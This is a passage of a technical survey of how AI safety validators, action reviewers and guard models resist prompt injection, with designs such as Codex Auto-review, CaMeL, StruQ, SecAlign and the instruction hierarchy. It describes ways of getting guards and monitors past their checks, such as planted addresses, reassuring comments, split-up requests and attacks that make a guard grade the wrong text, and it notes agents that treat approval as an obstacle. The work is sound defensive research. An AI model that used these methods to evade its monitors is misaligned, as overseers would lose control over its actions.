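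With only 15 discoveries, the difference could be luck. If the two systems were equally weak and the discoveries were independent, a split at least this favourable to the new system would occur about a quarter of the time. The new system also used a larger model to read the answers and protected a different main model, although Cunningham and colleagues don't think the change of main model matters much. Two later versions that also judged answers with their requests had rates as low or lower (5 in 569,000 queries and 1 in about 198,000). That makes luck less likely, but those versions changed the classifiers too.

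An exchange classifier reads the request as well as the answer, which exposes it to more of the attacker's writing. For example, it reads any claim in the prompt of a teaching purpose, which could reach an answer-only classifier only through the answer. The testers were free to exploit this and still found fewer weaknesses per query, so the context was probably worth the exposure for this kind of content. The first exchange classifier needed 50% more computing than the old pair of classifiers, but the latest version needs only 3.5% as much as the pair.

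### Reviewing code with the whole repository

A proposed change to a program can look correct and still break something elsewhere in the code. Most earlier automated reviewers received only the changed lines, sometimes with a little surrounding code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 reviewer caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could open the whole repository and run code. With only the changed lines, it still found many serious problems, but they were hard to pick out among the false alarms.

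OpenAI added the two abilities at the same time, so the result doesn't show what reading the repository contributes without running code. It also accepted more missed bugs in return for fewer false alarms, reasoning that engineers bypass a noisy reviewer. Most safety validators need a different tradeoff, because their approval lets an action run, while an engineer can ignore a review comment.

The reviewer now reads parts of the repository that outsiders may have written, including any reassuring comments like those Cloudflare tested. Trębacz and colleagues also want developers to be able to adjust how readily the reviewer comments, including through a repository file called AGENTS.md. Someone who can edit that file could make the reviewer comment less often. Running the code produces evidence that is harder to distort, since a code comment doesn't affect whether a program deletes a folder.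 However, a hostile program could still run harmlessly while the reviewer tests it.

### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI also chose a fuller input for the action reviewer in Codex. The agent normally works in a sandbox, where it can read files, edit certain folders and run local commands without network access. It has to ask for approval to do anything else. Since April 2026, users have been able to let a second Codex agent answer these requests.

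According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewer reads a compact transcript that typically includes the user's messages, the agent's updates to the user, relevant tool calls and their outputs, and the exact action awaiting approval. OpenAI leaves out the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also make read-only checks to find a missing fact, though it rarely does. Claude Code's reviewer, by contrast, receives neither the agent's updates nor the tool outputs.

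Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, explain that OpenAI built auto-review because constant requests for approval had led some users to give Codex full access and others to approve commands they didn't understand. A sizable minority inside the company had written rules that allowed every command beginning with "python". OpenAI has a separate agent decide whether to approve actions because the main agent, which is trying to finish a task, may treat the need for approval as one more obstacle. The reviewer is supposed to consider the user's intent, the environment and the action's likely effects, and tool outputs contain evidence about all three. But the researchers don't compare transcripts with and without tool outputs, so their results don't show whether the outputs help.

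| What OpenAI measured | Result | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed actions that the reviewer approved | 99.1% | Real requests inside OpenAI |
| All actions that went ahead | 99.93% | Real actions, most of them inside the sandbox and never reviewed |
| Overeager actions denied | 90.3% | Synthetic |
| Actions caused by prompt injection denied | 99.3% | Synthetic; remote code, leaked secrets and uploads only |
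| The same, with deletion and data tampering included | 90.2% | Synthetic |
| Agent records with at least one action denied | 96.1% | The hard part of a test set called MonitoringBench |

OpenAI illustrates the approval rates with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven denials, Codex found a safer alternative four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

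The 99.1% is the share of user-approved actions that the reviewer also approved. The 0.9% it denied would be its false positive rate if those users were always right, which the same post gives reason to doubt. On the synthetic cases, the false negative rate for injections is either 0.7% or 9.8%, depending on which categories one counts. Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer allowed most of the additional cases because they weren't serious enough to deny, and that researchers often agreed. That may be right, but the higher figure is more relevant to a company that worries about deleted files. OpenAI's reviewer missed 9.7% of overeager actions and Anthropic's missed 17%, but OpenAI's cases were synthetic and Anthropic's were real, so the two rates are weak evidence about which reviewer is better.

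OpenAI's testers also misled the reviewer into approving commands that the user hadn't approved. The company warns that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security and never evaluates what happens inside the sandbox.

The April reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking. *Purpose-Built Agent Models*, a blog post from that month, reports that OpenAI had just replaced the fixed model name in Codex's code with the label "codex-auto-review", which doesn't identify the underlying model. Anthropic, which commissioned a test of both companies' products, notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review around the end of July. The April figures may not apply to that version.

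In the office, a reviewer like this could check a €4,800 payment against the purchase order, because it would have both documents. It would also read anything else the supplier put in the email, such as a claim that the accounts department had already approved the payment.

One part of the Codex reviewer's context comes from software, not the transcript. When the reviewer denies an action, the user can select it from a list and approve it for a single retry. Codex then adds a note with developer-level authority that covers only that exact action. The reviewer can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. Because the note comes from the user's selection, a clerk's "yes, go ahead" about an invoice could not produce a note approving an action on a folder.

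### Facts that ordinary code can look up

Software can supply other facts in the same way, without passing on the text around them. For example, the same command can be routine or a leak, depending on whether it sends code to a public, private or trusted repository. Claude Code's reviewer used to depend on the user to say whether a repository was public. Anthropic now has the software check which kind of repository it is before the agent sends code to a shared one.

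Anthropic added this check after a two-week exercise with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that planted synthetic attacks in records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some successful attacks, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the reviewer more context: the repository's visibility, the state of its files, and rules about handling data. Apollo then tested the reviewer on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

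This is some of the best evidence that a validator can benefit from context without reading more hostile text. It doesn't separate the effect of the looked-up facts from that of the new rules, though, and Anthropic doesn't report how the changes affected false positives.

An outsider can't insert a persuasive message into a field that can hold only one of three words, but they may be able to change what the field describes. For example, an attacker's own repository can be private, so the software also has to check who owns it. It should get the owner's identity from the hosting service, not from a file in the project that anyone with edit access could change. For the office reviewer, software could report that an address belongs to a supplier on record and that the folder holds 14 confidential contracts. Those facts would mislead the reviewer if a criminal had taken over the supplier's mailbox,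 or if any employee could remove the "confidential" mark.

### Values in a fixed type

It usually takes a language model to tell whether an email asks for an invoice or for the contracts. The developer can give the email to a separate model that has no tools and let it return only a value of a fixed type, such as a number, a date or one item from a list. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) proposes this for agents. A quarantined agent reads the untrusted data, a privileged agent chooses the actions, and no free text passes from one to the other. Ordinary code has to enforce the type, because hostile text may cause the reading model to return something else.

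*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that must find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and returns only whether it contains an invoice. An attacker can get a hostile file marked as an invoice, but could have achieved as much by submitting a real invoice, and can't affect how any other file is treated.

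The notation for omission extends to this case. Let $m$ again be the text that outsiders may have written, and let $q$ be the reading model, which turns $m$ into a value $v$ from a fixed set $V$. For a given action $x$ and user messages $u$, the validator computes

$$s = f(p, u, x, v), \qquad v = q(m) \in V.$$

Even if hostile text controls the reading model completely, it can't push the score below

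$$\min_{v \in V} f(p, u, x, v).$$

When $V$ is small, the developer can calculate this limit. Suppose the reading model outputs the type of document requested (invoice, contract or other) and whether the email names a recipient, which gives six combinations. If the transfer of the folder scores well above the threshold in all six, no email can get it approved through these fields. Adding a free-text field for the supplier's reason would remove this protection, because $V$ would then include any argument the supplier could write.

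An attacker can still use hostile text to produce whichever of the six combinations suits them best, so a false answer to any of the questions should do limited damage. The questions should also be narrower than the verdict. If the reading model has to answer "Is this action safe?", it is acting as the validator while reading everything the developer meant to keep away from the validator. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes a monitor in which one role reads the untrusted content and another gives the verdict. The paper leaves this monitor out of its main comparison, so it remains unclear how much accuracy a validator loses in this arrangement.

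### Keeping track of where data came from

An email address or the body of a letter doesn't fit into a short list. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) suggested handling such values by reference. A privileged model takes the user's request and plans the actions. A quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted text. A controller, which is an ordinary program, sits between them and stores each piece of text under a variable name. To summarise an email, the privileged model instructs the controller to fetch the email, have the quarantined model summarise it, and display the result. The privileged model handles only the two variable names and never reads the email or the summary.

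An email therefore can't add a step to the plan, but it can change what a step acts on. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, credits researchers at Google DeepMind with finding this flaw in his design. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model reads the notes to find the address, so an instruction planted in them can make the model return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows the original plan but sends the document to the attacker.

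DeepMind's system, CaMeL, addresses this by tracking every value. The privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted version of Python, and a special interpreter runs it. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call. A policy might allow an email only if the recipient's address comes from a trusted source. An address extracted from the meeting notes would fail this check, whatever the notes said, and the system could then ask the user.

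The tags follow a value through the program. *CaMeLoT*, which adds a second check to CaMeL, ranks sources from trusted to untrusted and gives a value computed from several others the least trusted rank among them:

$$\text{rank}(y) = \max_i \, \text{rank}(x_i) \quad \text{when } y \text{ depends on } x_1, \ldots, x_n.$$

An address assembled from the company's records and one word of an email would therefore count as untrusted.

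CaMeL is a design for agents, but a validator could also use its tags. The office reviewer could learn from them that the recipient's address came from an email, that the attachment came from the contracts folder, and that only employees may read the attachment. The reviewer could refuse the transfer based on those facts without reading the email.

CaMeL's own policies apply to one tool call at a time, so they don't cover harm that depends on the order of steps. Nikolaou and colleagues convert the whole plan into a map of the states it can pass through, and a program checks every path before any tool runs. The program can enforce rules such as that nobody disconnects a computer without the incident team's approval, or that every opened ticket must eventually close. The map only approximates loops, so the check may reject some safe plans.

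Hostile text keeps some influence even here. It can alter the content of a permitted message, since the policy checks where the text came from and where it is going but not whether it is true. It can also gain control of the plan if the user's request allows this. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports two trials in which CaMeL, running without its policies, was asked to read a file and follow the file's instructions precisely. The agent wrote a program that turned each instruction into a tool call. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) states that the guarantee about the sequence of actions holds only if the quarantined model controls no part of that sequence, a condition this program breaks.

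Strict policies can also stop the agent from doing its job. In the *LLMbda* reruns, one category of attack succeeded in 138 of 141 trials on one model with the policies off. Turning the policies on stopped every attack, but the agent then completed far fewer of its tasks. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) found a similar trade-off on newly generated cases. CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 17.5% to 2.5% but completed only 27.5% of the tasks, while another defence, PromptArmor, let 7.5% of attacks through and completed 90% of the tasks. These percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 cases, so CaMeL's remaining 2.5% may be a single attack.

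*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) is more favourable, describing CaMeL's drawbacks on AgentDojo as comparatively modest. Differences in tasks and policies probably explain much of the disagreement. A company that sends the same few kinds of document to known suppliers could write rules that rarely interfere with its work. But someone has to write and maintain those rules, and Willison worries that users asked for approval too often will agree to everything.

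### Scoring the parts separately

Some validators have to read the untrusted text itself because it is the content under review. The developer can at least prevent one part of it from changing the verdict on another. The software splits the content into parts $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, such as separate files or messages, and the validator scores each one in a fresh input. The highest score decides:

$$s = \max_i f(p, x_i), \qquad \text{block if } s \ge \tau.$$

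When the validator scores each file separately, a reassuring comment in one file can't affect the score of another, and an attacker can't hide a harmful script among thousands of lines of library code stored in other files. Separate scoring also addresses a weakness that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe in a furniture shop's chatbot. Its classifier gives one verdict on whether a message is about furniture, so a user can get a forbidden question approved by adding a question about sofas. If software can separate the two questions, the forbidden one gets its own verdict.

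The price is more false alarms, because each harmless part is another chance to make a mistake. If the validator wrongly blocks a share $a$ of harmless parts, and its errors are independent, the false positive rate for a harmless input with $n$ parts is

$$1 - (1-a)^n.$$

At 0.5% per part, the overall rate for 20 parts is $1 - 0.995^{20}$, or about 9.5%. The table also shows the per-part rate needed to keep the overall rate at 0.5%.

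| Parts | Overall FPR at 0.5% per part | Rate per part needed for 0.5% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 9.5% | 0.025% |
| 100 | 39.4% | 0.005% |

A validator's errors are rarely independent. Twenty chapters of one toxicology textbook may all trigger false alarms for the same reason, in which case splitting the book adds few false alarms. If the false-alarm rate is 0.5% per part, the overall rate for 20 parts can range from 0.5%, if the errors always occur together, to 10%, if they never do. A developer should therefore measure the rate on whole inputs. Raising the threshold lowers the rate but lets more harmful parts through.

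Guards that check an answer while the main model is still writing it have the same difficulty, since a single flag stops the answer. The latest system from Cunningham and colleagues uses a probe that scores every token. In training, they average the scores over 16 neighbouring tokens so that one odd score doesn't stop a whole answer. A developer can also train a guard to base its verdict on the most harmful part of its input, which avoids many separate calls.

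Hostile text can still influence the score of the part that contains it. An attacker who knows where the software splits the input can put the reassurance in the same part as the harmful passage. They can also spread the harmful content across parts, as in the scattered requests that got past Anthropic's earlier classifiers. Every part may then score low, so the highest score is low too. Overlapping parts help only when the pieces lie close together. Scoring the whole input as well may let the validator connect distant pieces, but this requires one more call and adds some false alarms, and the rest of the input can again distract the validator during that call.

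A reviewer that scored each email alone would pass all twenty of the assistant's emails about prices. If the office's software tracked where each value came from, it could count how many figures from confidential contracts had gone to the same outside address that week, and give the reviewer that count with every new email.

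## Separating policy from content by format and training

A validator that screens incoming email for phishing has to read the email, and the email's author can write anything, including text that looks like part of the policy. The developer can mark where the policy ends and the email begins, and train the validator to treat the two differently.

### Ways to mark untrusted text

A delimiter is a heading or a line of symbols that the developer's template puts around the email to mark the intended boundary. A plain-text delimiter can't guarantee that boundary, because the email's author can type the same characters. The prompt then contains two possible boundaries, and the model can't determine which one the template inserted.

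Other kinds of software usually handle this problem by escaping. Before the email enters the template, a program alters any characters that could pass for a delimiter. This works for a database because its parser matches exact characters, but a language model may still treat an altered delimiter as a real one because the two look similar.

Kanwat (2026), in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, found that separating policy from content by format did little to protect a guard model. He studied how text inside the content can lead a guard to grade a different passage from the one its operator meant. His attack got all 75 harmful requests he tested past Shieldstral, a guard that Mistral AI released in August 2026. He had predicted that escaping the brackets in the content would solve the problem, but the attack still worked 88% of the time. It worked 91% of the time when software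 removed the imitation labels, and 93% when the template fenced off the content with a random marker. Adding a sentence to the policy telling the guard to disregard instructions inside the content made no difference, probably because the attack doesn't depend on an instruction.

A reserved token is an entry in the model's vocabulary that no typed text can produce. Software places one on each side of the email and converts the email into tokens separately, so a typed imitation becomes ordinary text. Outsiders then can't forge the boundary, provided the conversion covers every control token. Kanwat warns that some tokenizers' settings do not. But the model still has to learn what the reserved tokens mean. When Kanwat put two unused tokens around the content without training the model on them, a broader set of attacks succeeded 76.8% of the time, compared with 75.0% without the tokens.

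Spotlighting, which Hines, Lopez and colleagues proposed in 2024, marks all of the untrusted text instead of just its edges. Software may insert an unusual character between the words, or encode the whole email as a string of letters and digits that the model has to decode. The developer states in the prompt that text in this form is only data. Because everything the attacker writes is marked, the attacker can't end the block early by typing a closing line. The model still reads the content, though, so it can still believe a false claim that the accounts department approved the email. A small guard model trained on ordinary prose may also misread encoded text, so a developer should measure its accuracy on harmless and harmful content before using this method.

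Separate roles put the policy in the system block and the email in a user or tool block, which the model has already learned to treat differently. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) also adds a learned role signal to the model's internal representation of every token, so the label doesn't depend on a marker at the start of the block. Its published tests cover injection, prompt extraction and harmful requests to assistants.

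### Structured queries and preference training

A prompt that mixes policy and content has the same weakness as early payphones. The telephone network sent its control signals as tones on the line that carried the caller's voice, so people could make free calls with a toy whistle from a cereal box that produced the right tone. Telephone companies ended this by moving the signals to a separate channel. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) uses this history to explain its proposal, structured queries.

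In StruQ, the developer supplies the instruction and the data as two inputs. A program joins them with reserved separators and filters out any text in the data that could disrupt the format. The researchers then train the model on examples in which the data contains an extra instruction and the correct answer ignores it. If $z$ is such an input, $y^+$ is the answer to the developer's task, and $\pi_\theta$ gives the model's probabilities, training minimises

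$$L_{\text{StruQ}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid z).$$

On Llama and Mistral models, this approach brought the success rate of every manually written attack below 2%. Automated attacks succeeded more often. On Llama, the success rate of one fell from 97% to 9%, but that of another fell only from 97% to 58%.

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, thought that StruQ generalised poorly because its training showed the model only good answers. They added the bad answer $y^-$, which follows the planted instruction, and trained the model to prefer $y^+$. SecAlign uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which compares the trained model with a frozen copy $\pi_0$ from before this training:

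$$L_{\text{SecAlign}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid z)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid z)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid z)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid z)}\right]\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the comparison counts. The loss falls as the good answer becomes more likely relative to the bad one. Manually written attacks stopped working altogether, and automated ones succeeded less than 10% of the time in most cases.

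A validator that can only answer "safe" or "unsafe" would probably gain much less from the change. Chen and colleagues point out that in a classifier with few possible answers, encouraging the right one is almost the same as discouraging the wrong one. With exactly two answers the algebra confirms this. Let $\ell$ be the log-odds of the correct verdict, $\log(\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid z)/\pi_\theta(y^- \mid z))$, and $\ell_0$ its value before training. The two probabilities add up to 1, so the losses become

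$$L_{\text{StruQ}} = -\log\sigma(\ell), \qquad L_{\text{SecAlign}} = -\log\sigma(\beta(\ell - \ell_0)).$$

For a guard that gives a one-word verdict, the SecAlign and StruQ training objectives increase the same quantity and differ only in scale and starting point. SecAlign's advantage over StruQ on assistants is therefore weak evidence that preference training would improve such a guard. Preference training might matter more for a validator that writes out its reasoning before its verdict.

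### The instruction hierarchy

StruQ distinguishes two kinds of text. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), a paper by OpenAI researchers, ranks system messages first, then user messages, then tool results. OpenAI later added a developer role below the system. In an example from OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), a developer tells a maths tutor not to give away answers. When the user asks for one, the tutor should offer only a hint.

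Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule formally. Let $B_0$ be the set of all possible responses and $C_i$ the set that satisfies the $i$-th role's instructions, starting with the most trusted role. Then

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if some response satisfies both,} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A lower role can further restrict the model's responses but can't allow one that a higher role has ruled out. In the phishing example, the policy requires a verdict based on the email's features, so an instruction in the email to report it as safe has no effect on a model that follows this rule.

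The original training, like StruQ's, aimed to raise the probability of the desired answer. OpenAI used it in GPT-4o mini, but *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that an existing manual attack still scored 0.68 and 0.75 out of 1 against that model on two benchmarks.

IH-Challenge uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers that it has produced itself. A second model writes a hostile message $a_\theta$, testing drafts against the current version of the model in training. A short program then checks whether the answer $y$ obeys the higher-ranked message $h$. Training seeks

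$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[r_h(y)\right], \qquad y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h, a_\theta),$$

where $r_h(y)$ is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails. Guo and colleagues used programs because LLM judges made mistakes here. In one example, the attacker asked for a capitalised label, the model correctly kept to lower case, and the judge still declared the attacker the winner.

The researchers trained GPT-5-Mini this way and paid 127 people to attack the original and trained versions, with bounties for success. Testers succeeded in 36.2% of their assigned tasks against the original and 11.7% against the trained model. After training, the model's score on an internal set of fixed prompt injections rose from 0.44 to 1.00, and its win rate in ordinary chat against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%.

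Some prompt-based measures became less useful after this training. The "sandwich" defence, which repeats the operator's instruction after the untrusted text, made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly reduced its capability. On the trained model, the measures the researchers tried added little robustness and reduced capability more, and some made the model less robust. A developer who switches to a hierarchy-trained model should therefore retest the old warnings and reminders.

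Training against hostile text can also create false positives. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues also trained their model on harmless requests that an attacking model had rewritten to look forbidden. Without these requests, their model's average score on tests for unnecessary refusals fell from 0.950 to 0.831. A validator's training set needs the same kind of example, such as a genuine email from the security team that discusses phishing.

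### Feedback on each token

A model under attack sometimes answers the operator's question correctly and then adds the sentence the attacker wanted. SecAlign's comparison and a single reward both treat the answer as a whole, so neither can reinforce the correct part while penalising the added sentence. *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) gives feedback on each token instead.

The model in training answers an input $z$ that contains an injection. A frozen copy of the original model then scores the same answer, but it reads a clean input $z'$ from which the researchers have left out the injection. The feedback on token $y_t$ is

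$$A_t = \log \pi_0(y_t \mid z', y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid z, y_{<t}).$$

A token that makes sense only because of the injection is unlikely given the clean input, so it gets negative feedback and the model learns to avoid it.

Peng and colleagues compared training methods on Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model. Their first three tests come from the set Zverev and colleagues built to measure how well models separate instructions from data, and the last comes from the agent tasks in AgentDojo. The table shows attack success rates. The strongest attack used a model trained separately against each defended model, with ten attempts at each item.

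| Training | Fixed attacks | Simple adaptive attack | Strongest adaptive attack | Agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 99.0% | 97.9% | 26.7% |
| SecOPD | 1.3% | 0.2% | 9.0% | 4.7% |
| Reinforcement learning with one reward per answer | 15.0% | 2.3% | 61.2% | 0.7% |
| Meta-SecAlign, the 2025 successor to SecAlign | 28.9% | 5.5% | 94.0% | 5.5% |

Meta-SecAlign appears to resist prompt injection well until an attacker adapts to it. SecOPD withstands the adaptive attack much better, although the researchers acknowledge that a later attack may do more damage. Reinforcement learning gave the lowest attack success rate on agent tasks, but the model trained this way completed only 82.5% of normal agent tasks, compared with 90.7% for SecOPD.

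When a guard outputs only one token, feedback on each token is the same as feedback on the whole answer, so this advantage may also disappear. The method also teaches the model to reason as if the injection weren't there. Peng and colleagues note that this could hamper a detector that looks for signs of an attack in the model's reasoning. This matters for a validator because its operator would normally want to know about the attempt.

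The boundary can also weaken over time. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tested a released 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign on 2,002 agent episodes. No planted instruction worked immediately, but 11.8% of those designed to act later succeeded at the next turn. By then, the instruction had moved from the untrusted data block into the conversation history. A validator that reads history therefore needs every old tool result to keep its original source label.

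### From assistants to validators

The published tests of StruQ, SecAlign, the original hierarchy and SecOPD used assistants and agents. IH-Challenge comes closest to a test on validators. In some of its tasks, the model classifies a message that an attacker wrote, but the rules are simple enough for a program to check. Guo and colleagues also used the trained model to monitor its own answers for violations of the hierarchy, and the monitor could see the whole conversation. It reduced the human testers' success rate from 11.7% to 7.1%. Neither test involved a safety policy that requires judgement about harm.

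An assistant can often treat a planted instruction as if it weren't there. A phishing validator can't ignore any part of an email, because every sentence is evidence. If the email says that a security filter has already approved it, the sentence contains no command, so the instruction hierarchy has no conflict to resolve. The validator should consider the claim without trusting it. Training it to answer as if the sentence were absent would be wrong, because a false claim of approval is a reason to suspect the email.

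OpenAI trained the gpt-oss-safeguard models specifically as validators. They read a developer's policy and reason about whether content violates it. According to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), their training included conflicts between roles, with the correct answer following the system message over the developer and the developer over the user. In one test, a user message tries to make the model say a phrase that the system message forbids unless a secret condition is met. Higher scores are better:

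| Model | General-purpose version | Safeguard version |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.780 | 0.728 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.639 | 0.512 |

Both safeguard models scored lower than the models they came from, which had already scored below the 0.917 that *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports for OpenAI's o4-mini. The larger safeguard model improved from 0.832 to 0.993 on another test, which measures whether a user can extract the system message. OpenAI doesn't know why the safeguard models tend to do worse on these tests. It also stresses that the tests measure the models in chat, a use it doesn't recommend, so the scores aren't error rates for classification.

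Kanwat's tests suggest that the chat score would be a poor guide to those error rates. He ran the smaller model as a guard, with the policy in the system role and the content in a user message, and tried attacks on 113 items the guard had flagged. Text that only gave instructions got at most 6.2% of these items past the guard, although a direct order had worked on 20% of 30 requests in an earlier check. The attack that led the guard to grade the wrong passage succeeded on 71.7% of the items. The role boundary didn't prevent this, even though the content couldn't change the policy.

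### Training a guard on the most harmful part

Kanwat's defence trains the guard to score the whole content at least as high as its most harmful part. Let $f_0$ be the original guard and $f_\theta$ the trained one. If the content $x$ consists of the parts $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, the aim is

$$f_\theta(p, x) \ge \max\bigl(f_0(p, x),\, f_0(p, x_1),\, \ldots,\, f_0(p, x_n)\bigr).$$

The right-hand side is the target score for each training example. The first term keeps any harm that the original guard detects only when it reads the parts together. Kanwat generated the attacked examples himself, so he knew where the parts began and ended. After training, the guard reads the content in a single call, instead of the one call per part that scoring them separately at run time would take.

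Shieldstral's training set had 16,250 examples, including 1,250 harmless documents, such as forms and chat logs, whose layout resembles a prompt. These train the guard not to flag text because of its structure alone. Training took about 17 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

The table compares the versions on attack types that Kanwat excluded from training. The last column covers harmless content to which he added a harmful part, which the guard should flag.

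| Version of the guard | Attack success | Harmful additions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.0% | 100% |
| Reserved tokens only | 76.8% | 100% |
| Trained on the most harmful part | 0.8–1.6% | 100% |
| The same, with reserved tokens | 0.9% | 100% |
| Trained to judge as if the addition were absent | 2.1% | 0.8% |

The range in the third row comes from two training runs. Reserved tokens changed the trained guard's result by less than a point. The choice of training target matters more for the guard in the last row, which learned, much as in SecOPD, to answer as if it had read the clean text. It resisted the attack almost as well, but it also learned to ignore the added part, so an attacker could put the harmful text there. The guard trained on the most harmful part still flagged 95.5% to 98.7% of such cases when the harmful additions were new to it.

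The defence doesn't improve the guard's ordinary judgement, because its training targets come from the original guard. Shieldstral missed about 53% of the harmful items in Kanwat's clean test sample both before and after training. The formula for the false negative rate under attack, $m + (1-m)\,\text{ASR}$, gives roughly 88% for the original guard and 54% for the trained one. Training therefore removes most of the attack's effect, but the guard still misses more than half of the harmful content.

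Kanwat also tried training on the correct labels instead of the original guard's scores. That version caught 83% to 85% of harmful items, but its false positive rate rose from about 6% to between 13% and 15%. It also flagged only about 8% of the harmful additions. Labels that counted harm anywhere in the content might prevent these misses, but he didn't test them.

The side effects of the training differ between guards. Shieldstral's false alarms on harmless content containing a harmless imitation of the prompt rose from 0.2% to 0.7%. The same training reduced attack success on a small version of Llama Guard 3 from 82.0% to 2.5%, but raised its false alarms on such content from 2.4% to 22.5%. Kanwat can't explain the difference. An office whose staff often paste forms or chat logs into emails would have to check the false alarm rate before adopting the defence.

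Attackers who adapt are a larger problem. A search guided by the trained guard's score got 47 of 50 harmful items past it. With reserved tokens, the number fell to 34. This was the only result in which the tokens clearly helped, and each figure comes from a single trained guard. For 26 of the 47 items, harmless text that didn't imitate the prompt was also enough to get them past the guard. The guard had learned which text to grade, but harmless text around it could still lower the grade.

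A fixed catalogue of attacks cleared only 4 of the 50 items, which suggests that an operator should keep scores private. Keeping them private won't stop an attacker who can run their own copy of the same open-weight guard. The main results come from one guard, and the texts were short and in English. Kanwat didn't test tool results or long conversations, so it is unclear how well the defence would work for an action reviewer. He advises training the guard and never acting on its verdict alone.

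### What a fixed answer format achieves

A developer can also restrict the validator's output to a few permitted answers. Hostile text then can't make the validator reveal its policy or write a message to the next model in the chain. It can still influence which answer the validator gives, because the score $f(p, x)$ depends on every token of $x$. *StruQ*, by Chen and colleagues, illustrates prompt injection with a model that may only answer yes or no to whether an email is a sales pitch, and a planted line makes it answer "no". Jev also chooses from preset answers. Its vendor acknowledges that hostile content can change which one it gives, and tests by Li and colleagues confirmed this.

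The format does prevent one kind of mistake if ordinary software enforces it. On some attacked inputs, gpt-oss-safeguard returned several verdicts instead of one. Kanwat counted an item as flagged if any verdict reported a violation, and by that rule two kinds of attack succeeded about 3% of the time. If he had counted only the last verdict, they would have succeeded 87% to 91% of the time. The office's software should therefore accept exactly one verdict and hold the email if it receives none or several.

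## Combining the validator with other checks

Kanwat advises never acting on a guard's verdict alone, which leaves open what to combine it with. Ordinary software can refuse an action without interpreting any text, so a persuasive email can't sway it. A second model can catch some of what the validator misses, but it may make the same mistakes.

### Limits that ordinary software enforces

In the office, the operator could build a mail tool that sends attachments only to addresses the company had on file before the task, and never sends anything from the contracts folder. The transfer would then fail even if the reviewer approved it. The supplier can't get around this by writing a better email, because the tool only compares an address with a list. An attacker would have to get onto the list or take over an account already on it.

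Claude Code applies rules of this kind before it consults its reviewer. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that a deny rule blocks a matching action in every mode, and that no mode automatically approves an action that matches an ask rule. Claude Code also has "hard deny" rules, which Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes as prose that the reviewer reads. The user's wishes can't override these rules, but the reviewer still has to recognise that a rule covers the action, and hostile text could interfere with that. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends a deny rule in the settings that administrators manage.

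Fixed patterns can express only some rules. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examines security rules that developers wrote in CLAUDE.md files. An automatic classifier estimated that Claude Code's built-in controls could cover 16.6% of them, and human checks suggested that this estimate was too high. A rule such as "never commit secrets" depends on what a file contains, which permission patterns don't inspect.

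Lists of permitted destinations work for network traffic too. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a policy that lets Codex agents used by the company's staff reach expected sites, blocks others, such as the text-sharing site Pastebin, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Administrators can prevent users from overriding such requirements. Data can still leak through a permitted site if an attacker has an account there.

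Chrome's design limits which websites an agent can use during a task. Parker describes one list of sites the agent may only read and another of sites where it may also click and type. The browser can withhold everything else, including an advertisement embedded in a permitted page. If a hostile product review hijacked an agent that was buying a T-shirt, the agent couldn't send data from the shop to an unrelated site. A model that never sees web content selects the relevant sites, and the browser enforces that selection. The first version tracked only the sites where the agent may act, so it didn't separately limit reading.

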